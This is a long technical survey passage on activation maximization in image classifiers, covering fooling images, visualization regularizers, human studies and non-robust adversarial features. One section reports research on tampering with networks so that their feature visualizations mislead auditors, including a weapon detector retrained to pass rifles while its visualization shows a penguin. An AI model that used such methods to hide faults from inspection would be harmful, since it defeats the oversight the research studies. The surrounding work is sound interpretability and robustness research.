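The checkerboard pattern in the gradient is part of the cause. Suppose a layer's filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. Every second pixel along a row then falls inside two filter positions, and the rest fall inside one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls inside four, two or one. Some pixels therefore tend to have larger gradients than their neighbours whatever the image shows, and each step adds a little of this grid to the image.

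The objective also contains no information about photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Gradient ascent changes each pixel separately and does not favour smooth images over speckled ones. Some of the apparent noise may be non-robust features, which carry information about the class.

### The first fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognizable pictures. They used AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, which was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Most of their images came from an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The program stored the best image so far for every class. It repeatedly picked a stored image and altered it at random. If the network scored the new image higher for any class than the image stored for that class, the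 new image replaced the stored one.

The search used two ways of describing an image. The direct description lists every pixel value, and random changes to the list tend to look like static. The indirect description is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. People choosing pictures by eye had already used this second method to evolve recognizable objects, so it can produce them.

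Within 50 generations, LeNet classified unrecognizable images as each of the digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, higher than AlexNet's median of 60.3% on real photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image, which looked different and received 99.99% confidence.

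The patterned images often contained something characteristic of the class, such as orange against blue water for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. Separate runs produced different patterns for the same class.

Some of these patterns also fooled other networks. A second copy of AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first, but both copies were at least 99% confident for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. When the outputs of three networks were averaged, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

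Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This failed with LeNet. Even after they repeated the cycle of evolving images and retraining until they had a fifteenth network, new images fooled it with a median confidence of 99.15%. With AlexNet, adding 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the human-guided project into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of the drawing program, which is easier than learning the features that define a starfish.

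### Tests on newer networks

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these attacks on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. AlexNet had appeared to resist static because the search was short. Its median confidence was 26% after 8,000 tries per class, close to the original result, and 99.9% after 50,000. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static, reaching 95% in 8,000 tries.

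They also introduced a simpler attack that starts with a black image. At each of 50,000 steps, it sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. The final images are almost entirely black, with 1% to 4% of their pixels changed. The table gives the median confidence in the target class before and after the researchers retrained each network with a fooling class.

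| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved static | Nearly blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining helped in only one case out of nine, ResNet-50 against static. But this was a weaker test than the 2015 one because it retrained only each network's last layer, leaving the features beneath it unchanged. The attack using nearly blank images also had three times as many tries against the retrained networks. The medians also don't show that the networks had some resistance before retraining, when the mean confidence for nearly blank images was only 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50.

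A follow-up, *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), attacked DINOv3, a 2025 image encoder that turns each picture into a list of numbers rather than assigning it a class. Similar pictures should get similar lists. For each ImageNet class, the researchers averaged the lists for 50 photographs, then added coloured dots to a white image to bring its list closer to that average. With about 0.6% of the colour values changed, 85.8% of the dotted images were closer to their target than to any of the other 999 classes. Their median similarity to the target was 0.637, slightly higher than the 0.610 for real photographs. Across the three sizes of DINOv3 tested, the success rate fell from 96.5% for the smallest to 72.5% for the largest, given the same number of tries. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, was also vulnerable.

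Current vision networks can still be fooled. Gradients, evolution and one-dot-at-a-time search all lead to high-scoring images that show nothing recognizable, so the strangeness is unlikely to come entirely from the search procedure. Slight cropping or compression sharply reduced the success of the dotted images, and only 0.2% of those made for DINOv3 hit their target in CLIP, where chance would give 0.1%. This suggests that they exploit one network's quirks. The evolved patterns transferred much better, so they probably contain features that several networks share.

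### What each regularizer forbids

Researchers who want to learn what a network detects, rather than how to fool it, add regularization to the search. The simplest approach is to maximize s(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for unrealistic images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest regularization.

**Pixel penalties.** An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values after subtracting the average photograph, discourages extreme colours. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the image by 1% towards the average at every step, the pictures became more recognizable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. A total-variation penalty discourages static by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Total-variation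 penalties and blurring also suppress real edges and fur. With heavier blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some of the pictures became clearer.

Before each step, the program randomly shifts, resizes or rotates the image slightly, so the search maximizes the average score over many versions of it. This rules out patterns that score highly only when exactly aligned with the pixel grid. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

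**Fourier parameterization.** Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to pixel-sized ripples. Olah and colleagues adjusted these waves instead of pixels, scaling them so that fine ripples no longer had an advantage. They also measured how red, green and blue tend to vary together in photographs, and searched along colour axes without that correlation. Every image is still reachable and the score has the same peaks, but these changes affect which peak the search climbs and how fast. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the better pictures came from a faster search or from reaching a different peak.

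**A fixed magnitude spectrum.** In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported that the Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many random transformations one adds. Its images for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, while its images for older networks did not. Their method, MACO, gives every wave the average strength it has in real photographs and lets the search change only its phase, meaning where its crests fall. This prevents the search from adding extra static. But people recognize objects mainly from phase, so the search can still change most of what they rely on, and it can produce scenes that would never appear in a photograph.

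Constraining the images to look more natural can lower the logits they reach, an effect Fel and colleagues measured on a transformer called FlexiViT. MACO also uses random crops and added noise, and removing both raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class. A better constraint can still improve both the logit and the resemblance to photographs. Complete MACO images had higher logits than those from the complete Fourier recipe (5.1 against 3.2) and were also closer to photographs.

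*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images by matching a network's responses to real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. It records how strongly each channel responds at each position in photographs of a class, then adjusts a new image until each channel's responses, sorted from weakest to strongest, match the sorted responses to the photographs. An image covered in dog faces matches poorly because it gives a face channel too many high values. For ResNet50, CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images, compared with 12.9% of MACO's, 6.7% of the Fourier method's and 69.1% of real photographs.

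This comparison makes MACO look worse than other tests do. ResNet50 itself gave only 29% of the MACO images their intended label, which is possible because raising one logit can raise others even more. In tests by Fel and colleagues, six other networks correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a related network, ResNet50V2. The results evidently depend a good deal on the network and the settings.

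**Search inside a trained generator.** *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen et al., 2016) used an image generator as the prior. The search changes the generator's latent vector h, or code, to maximize s(G(h)), the score of the resulting image. It can therefore reach only images that the generator can produce. It can still reach unusual codes, so *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) also placed a prior on the code. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes the objective as a sum of separate terms, some for realism and some for the requested class, which users can swap. Each step therefore balances a higher score against a more plausible code.

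The only stricter rule is to choose among existing photographs. The images are then natural, but the researcher learns nothing about inputs outside the collection.

### Recipes in use in 2025

Recent interpretability work mostly uses the middle of this range. Zhu and Cangelosi combined the Fourier method with random shifts, resizing and rotation to optimize images for class logits in four networks. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wing textures for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the whole insect many times, while the images from ViT-B/16 were diffuse and had no clear boundaries.

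Jacob Cannell predicted that a discriminator holds too little information to generate realistic images, and so far this holds, at least for ordinary classifiers. With no generative model and only crude assumptions about photographs, optimization produces recognizable parts and textures but not convincing photographs. Even that is more than one might expect if classifiers learned only the boundaries between categories. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their images also fall short of photorealism, although their method uses extra information from real images. Images from networks trained to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs show less of the noise.

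Other researchers have changed the target instead of the prior. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph and used MACO to maximize their sum. ResNet-50 gave 92% of the resulting images the same label as the original photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and maximized six of its features instead, which raised the transformer's figure to 99%. Since the regularizer was the same in both cases, the poor result came from targeting individual neurons and was not evidence of a flaw in the transformer's concept of the class.

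In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) also generated images that maximize features from a sparse autoencoder. One image began as noise, developed round shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts such as "horse" from a network's activations. They then trained a second set whose positive examples were all images that the first set had wrongly classified as containing the concept. The second set still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept rather than things that accompany it, so the researchers used feature visualization to examine what the probes respond to.

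### The dilemma of the prior

A stronger prior makes the image look more natural, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the natural look comes from the learned concept or from the prior. Olah and colleagues raised this problem for learned priors, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the concept's contribution from the prior's when the search is limited to images a generator can produce.

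The earlier example of two classes on a line shows exactly what information is lost. The first classifier's score was 2x everywhere, while the second's was the same up to x = 6 and then fell, so a search up to x = 10 returned 10 for the first and 6 for the second. Adding a prior with the mean and variance of the two classes combined, 0 and 2, changes the objective to s(x) + λ log p(x). For the first classifier, this means maximizing 2x − λx²/4, which gives x = 4/λ. When λ is at least 2/3, this is no greater than 6, so the second classifier gives the same result. At λ = 1, for example, both searches return 4, and the result doesn't show that the scores differ beyond x = 6.

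A serious error would be just as invisible. Suppose the first classifier had a defect that raised its score at x = 8 above the normal 16. At λ = 1, the search would still return 4 unless the defect pushed that score above 20. A regularized search can therefore return a natural-looking image even when the classifier has an error at the extreme, as long as the prior outweighs the error.

The problem is greater with *VITAL*, whose basic version for classes leaves the class score out of the objective. The program matches the image's responses in earlier layers to those produced by photographs that people have already labelled. Scrambling the final layer, which turns those responses into class scores, would therefore leave the image unchanged. Such an image can show which features of a dog the network preserves, but not which image would get the highest possible dog score.

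Weak priors have the opposite drawback, since checkerboard patterns and speckle from the optimization may dominate the images. Realism is also not always desirable. Fel and colleagues point out that revealing a misleading feature the network relies on may require an image unlike any natural one.

A controlled comparison can reveal some of what a strong prior hides. If an experimenter changes only the classifier and keeps the generator, starting codes and number of steps the same, any consistent difference between the images must come from the classifiers. The comparison doesn't cover images that the generator cannot make, which is where problems should occur according to the argument about extremes.

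## Whether optimized images describe a network's ordinary behaviour

Interpretability researchers mostly want to know how a network handles photographs. An optimized image helps with that only if the patterns that most activate a unit (a neuron or a channel) are also the ones it responds to in photographs. Several groups have tested this by tampering with networks, measuring activity inside untouched ones, and asking people to predict activations.

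### Networks modified to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues took Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its visualization. They started with two existing outputs, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that appear during a visualization. Three more units combine these, where k is a number larger than any activation of F or D:

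B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

For a photograph, B is zero and C equals F, so A responds to feathers. For an image made by the search, C is zero and B equals D. The search starts from noise, which E already labels as artificial, so it follows the gradient of D throughout and produces an image of a doughnut.

Replacing D with a filter containing a picture such as the Mona Lisa makes the visualization show that picture. The researchers also used the circuit to swap the visualizations of all the class outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E is right 99.5% of the time. Even on photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes, the modified network gave the same prediction as the original 98.6% of the time.

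A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually cause much larger activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for every photograph and switch on only when activations exceed the range photographs cause. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Anyone who inspected the architecture could find these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, added nothing and instead gave the existing weights some further training. One part of the training objective keeps activations on a sample of photographs as they were. The other part reshapes the unit's activation in the region between the search's usual starting noise and a chosen target image t, so that it equals

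constant − (γ/2)‖t − x‖².

The gradient of this function is γ(t − x), which points directly at the target t. Each step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ, so the search converges to t if the steps are small enough. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but in experiments the attack also affected searches with random shifts and resizing.

In one test, Bareeva and colleagues altered ResNet-50 to make its visualization of "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualization reproduced the dog's fur and eyes and the green of the ball, though not the whole scene. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and its "wolf spider" output distinguished wolf spiders from other things as well as before. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 sizes of one design, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy and the largest about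 2.

They also trained a weapon detector, built on CLIP, to label assault rifles as harmless. The visualization of its internal rifle feature originally showed a rifle, which could have helped an auditor discover the fault. After the attack it showed a penguin, while the detector went on passing rifles as harmless. A simple check exposes the deception: none of the 100 test photographs that most activated the feature showed a penguin. (This check isn't foolproof, because other researchers have manipulated which photographs activate a unit most.)

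These attacks show that a network's behaviour on photographs barely constrains what its visualizations look like. The visualizations of untampered networks may still be accurate, since nothing in ordinary training would insert a hidden image of a penguin.

### Activity inside an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues also ran their layer-by-layer comparison on an unmodified Inception-V1. They made ten optimized images for each of ten classes. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from these images and the activations from photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

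Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity score for optimized images was close to 0, meaning that an optimized cat caused activity about as similar to that of a photographed cat as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain this. When the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from a dataset that shares no classes with ImageNet, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still caused much more similar activity than an optimized image and a photograph of its class did, except in the last few layers.

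Geirhos and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. A picture covered in twenty dog faces could cause unusual activity in most layers and still correctly show that the unit responds to dog faces. They also tested only the class outputs of one network, using only the method from *Feature Visualization*.

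Passing the comparison would not prove that a visualization is accurate either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would cause the same activity as the photographs, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's activation f(x) on a new input from even a perfect visualization of its highest and lowest points. Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

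The proof uses two simple functions of x, for x from 0 to 1, that a network can represent exactly. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have their lowest value at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, so they can have the same visualization. But at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

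| What one knows about the function | Guarantee from its highest and lowest points |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It never decreases, or never increases | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
| It is a flat plane over two or more inputs | Exact in some cases, no better than the midpoint in others |
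| It is a straight line over one input | Exact |

This is a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces functions that mislead this way, and note that people can still predict well if their guesses happen to suit the unit. The argument also applies to explanations that use the photographs that activate a unit most, so it is not a reason to prefer photographs to optimized images.

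The theorem suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and the researchers found some support for this. Across 84 units, people tended to do better on those where the gradient kept nearly the same direction over the first steps of a search (a correlation of 0.36). But a second measure, based on how straight the whole path was, had no relationship with people's performance.

### Whether the images help people

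*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from optimized images. In the main task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either optimized or taken from ImageNet. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range to make the task as easy as possible.

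Photographs helped people more than optimized images did, although both helped. People were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. Neither experience with neural networks nor selecting units for being easy to interpret made a significant difference. Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the questions are about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs.

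Olah and colleagues made the main defence of optimized images, arguing that optimization can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause, while photographs cannot. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, for example, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so if the unit detects eyes, the image need not include the rest of the face.

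Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this defence in an experiment with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and one with the patch where it lowered the activation least. Participants looked at nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which patch covers it.

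| Task | No references | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph: 18 references, 10 people | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same task: 18 references, second experiment | – | 72% | 91% |
| The same task: one reference | – | about 65% | 73% |
| Choose the less damaging patch: 9 references | 60% | about 68% | 66–67% |

The optimized images gave no significant advantage over photographs in the patch task. Mixing the two, or blurring all but the most important part of each photograph, made no real difference either. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time, without any reference images.

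This is evidence that people get little causal knowledge from the images, but it is weaker evidence that the images contain none. The patches were all one size, so they could not cover a small cause precisely. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the task may have been too hard to separate good explanations from mediocre ones.

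In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran human experiments on nine networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. The newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

A more modest defence is that optimized images are good for forming hypotheses. For example, the weapon detector's visualization correctly pointed to rifles before the attack. Olah and colleagues wrote that visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs.

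### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* matches a network's responses to photographs, which, for units inside the network, risks losing the advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed. If a unit detects beaks and most of the reference photographs show birds on grass, matching every response would put grass in the picture too. Görgün and colleagues therefore work backwards from the unit to estimate how much each earlier response contributes to its activation, and give more weight to those that contribute more. In one of their examples, this removes background features from the visualization of a unit that detects ears. The result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

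Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the mistake is to look for a maximum at all. Maximizing an activation minus a penalty gives the mode of a distribution, and like the all-heads sequence of coin tosses, a mode can be unlike anything typical. They ask instead how a preference for high activation would change the distribution of natural images, p(x). Out of all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they pick the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from p. Its formula is

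q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is the activation, β is the strength of the preference and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a tilted distribution with an activation in place of the log probability of a class. If two images have the same activation, their relative frequency stays as it was in p, so the method adds no preference except for the activation itself. In practice, a diffusion model supplies p, and the gradient of s adjusts the image at each denoising step.

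Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features from DINOv3, using sets of four images per feature. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. The people gave the method an average of 2.92 and MACO an average of 1.92, at about the same level of activation.

However, a clear image isn't necessarily an accurate one, and the raters didn't have to predict any activations. The rating study also included no sets of real photographs, which had done better than optimized images in experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior, like other strong priors, can also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

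### What one maximizing image can establish

A single maximizing image can suggest what a unit responds to in ordinary inputs. If the image for "starfish" shows orange against blue, a researcher can change the colours in photographs of starfish and see whether the score falls. The image alone cannot show that the network relies on those colours in photographs, let alone that it classifies photographs badly. The network with swapped visualizations, for example, was almost as accurate as the original.

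An optimized image can tell us more about the network's behaviour on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, because it is an extreme input. Running the network on the finished image gives its score, however the search found it. If that score is higher than the score of every face in a collection of photographs, and people agree that the image doesn't show a face, the network ranks at least one non-face above all those faces. This is true even if the search method produced some of the image's speckle, because the network scored the image with the speckle included.

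Optimized images can score higher than real photographs in models of the brain as well as in classifiers. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized for a model that predicts human brain activity. The image activated the model's version of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. But a program that used this activation to choose the most face-like picture would still choose the optimized image over the photograph.

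The search sometimes misses the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues studied a network trained to resist small changes to its inputs and found photographs that activated some units slightly more than the optimized images did.

The evidence that visualizations can misrepresent ordinary behaviour is a problem for interpretability, but it doesn't rebut Nate Soares's remark, which was about maximized inputs. The unit built from feathers and doughnuts is an artificial example of the failure he described. It is almost always right about feathers in photographs, but a search for its strongest input finds a doughnut. Its makers designed it to fail this way, so it shows that such a concept is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

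## Non-robust features and what unnatural images are evidence of

Even without deliberate manipulation, ordinary training regularly produces networks that respond to patterns people can't see. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, photographs that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. The usual attack follows the gradient to raise the score of a wrong class, as activation maximization does, but keeps the image within a small distance of the original photograph. If the patterns it adds carry real information about the class, a strange maximizing input may show something the network is right to use.

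### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to see:

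E[inf_{δ ∈ Δ} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose each photograph of a cat or a dog gives two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first is easy to see and averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is a faint pattern that averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, both have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can move the measurements by a distance of 0.2, the usefulness of the visible one falls to 0.72, while that of the faint one falls to −0.89, so it points to the wrong animal.

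The most accurate classifier uses both measurements. Its log odds for "cat" are 8x₁ + 80x₂, and it is right 99.8% of the time, but 49% under attack. A classifier that uses only the visible measurement is right 97.7% of the time, and 94.5% under attack. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it favours the classifier that uses both.

With the same numbers, gradient ascent on the first classifier's log odds moves the image ten times as far along the faint pattern as along the visible one. The average dog, however, differs from the average cat ten times as much along the visible pattern as along the faint one. The search therefore produces an image full of the faint pattern, even though the classifier is as accurate as possible on real photographs. This may be why maximizing inputs look strange. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for normally distributed classes. They showed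 that, in the worst case over possible class averages, training against small attacks brings the gradient closer to the direction from one class average to the other.

### Two training experiments

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first removed them from the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using a network trained to resist small attacks. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same responses in the network's last layer before the class scores. They gave the adjusted image the training photograph's label. Any features the robust network doesn't use still come from the unrelated photograph, so they don't help predict the label.

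They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on untouched photographs, with and without attacks. As a control, they made another set of images by matching the responses of an ordinary network. The attack sizes in the table are distances measured with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

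| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Training against attacks, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

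Changing only the images gave the third network considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and not only from how networks learn.

The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph just enough for an ordinary network to assign it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. In one version of the dataset, pictures from each class received the label of the next class on the list, so every picture looks mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless put 43.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs in their true class, where guessing would give 10%. In another version, which used random wrong labels, the figure was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the corresponding figures were 64.4% and 87.9%.

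The networks had never seen a visible clue they could use to find the right answer, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of each class. In the terms used earlier, these patterns pass the direct test for real features that people do not use.

### Alterations that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples fail that test. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still give the correct label. The attacks were meant to avoid patterns that any network would learn from the data. Under one measure of distance, a standard attack made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label 82.5% of the time. The new attack fooled its target 99.3% of the time but a fresh network only 1.7%.

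Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table below shows how often the newly trained network gave unmodified photographs their true label and the next label on the list. The first two rows come from Ilyas and colleagues and the other two from Nakkiran, whose attacks could change an image five times as much.

| How the training images were altered | True label | Next label on the list |
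|---|---|---|
| Standard attack on an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard attack on a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Standard attack on an ordinary network, larger changes | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Attack designed not to fool other networks | 2.8% | 70.8% |

In the second and fourth rows, the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the alterations, so it learned the shifted labels from what is visible in the pictures.

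A simpler example shows how a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were nearly all black or nearly all white, added a little noise to every pixel, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear rule can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network became fragile by memorizing the wrong labels, and it was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

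The online journal Distill published this response in 2019 with several others. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that faint traces of ordinary, visible features in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) objected to the definition of such features. Adding a fragile term with no predictive value to a useful robust feature can produce a function that counts as useful and non-robust.

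Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones and could therefore pass on what that network had learned. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network trained on such mistakes will learn the same association, which holds for real photographs of frogs.

The original team replied to all of these in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that some adversarial examples exploit only a network's own mistakes and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that Goh's leakage cannot explain the experiment with shifted labels, because the visible features there point to the wrong class. A good feature with a useless term added cannot explain it either, because an attack would reverse only the useless term,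 and a new network could not learn the true classes from that. They accepted that one network's knowledge passes to another, but pointed out that this can improve accuracy on real photographs only if the alterations contain something that predicts the photographs' labels.

These replies largely succeed for standard attacks, though they show only that an attack adds some useful patterns, not that everything it adds is useful. They don't settle the case of fooling images, which may lie much further from the data. Measuring how much of a fooling image consists of useful features would require running the same retraining test on fooling images.

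### Whether the patterns help in other kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They made training images by matching the responses of ordinary and robust classifiers, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their first experiment, and used them to train networks without labels in three ways. One was contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The other two were filling in hidden patches and removing noise, as a diffusion model does. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

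For each kind of training, Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same training achieves on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across ordinary classification and the three other tasks was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful for one kind of training but not really informative about images.

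This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The images with non-robust features still mostly show the unrelated photographs they started as. Training a network to fill in missing patches pushes it to represent those visible contents much more than a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label perfectly. The low ratio shows that the patterns are a small part of the image's content, but not that they are uninformative.

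Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fooled classifiers with other architectures, but seldom fooled networks trained on a different task, even when the architecture was the same. So when several ordinary classifiers agree about a strange image, such as a maximized input, their agreement may reflect their shared training more than anything a differently trained network would detect.

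Li and colleagues also questioned the robust features. When they used contrastive learning to train a network on the images matched to a robust classifier, the network's accuracy under a strong attack was only 0.23%. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make every kind of network robust.

### Features that share directions inside a network

A fragile response may also come from how a network stores its features. Many interpretability researchers think of a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the network can represent many more than n features by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

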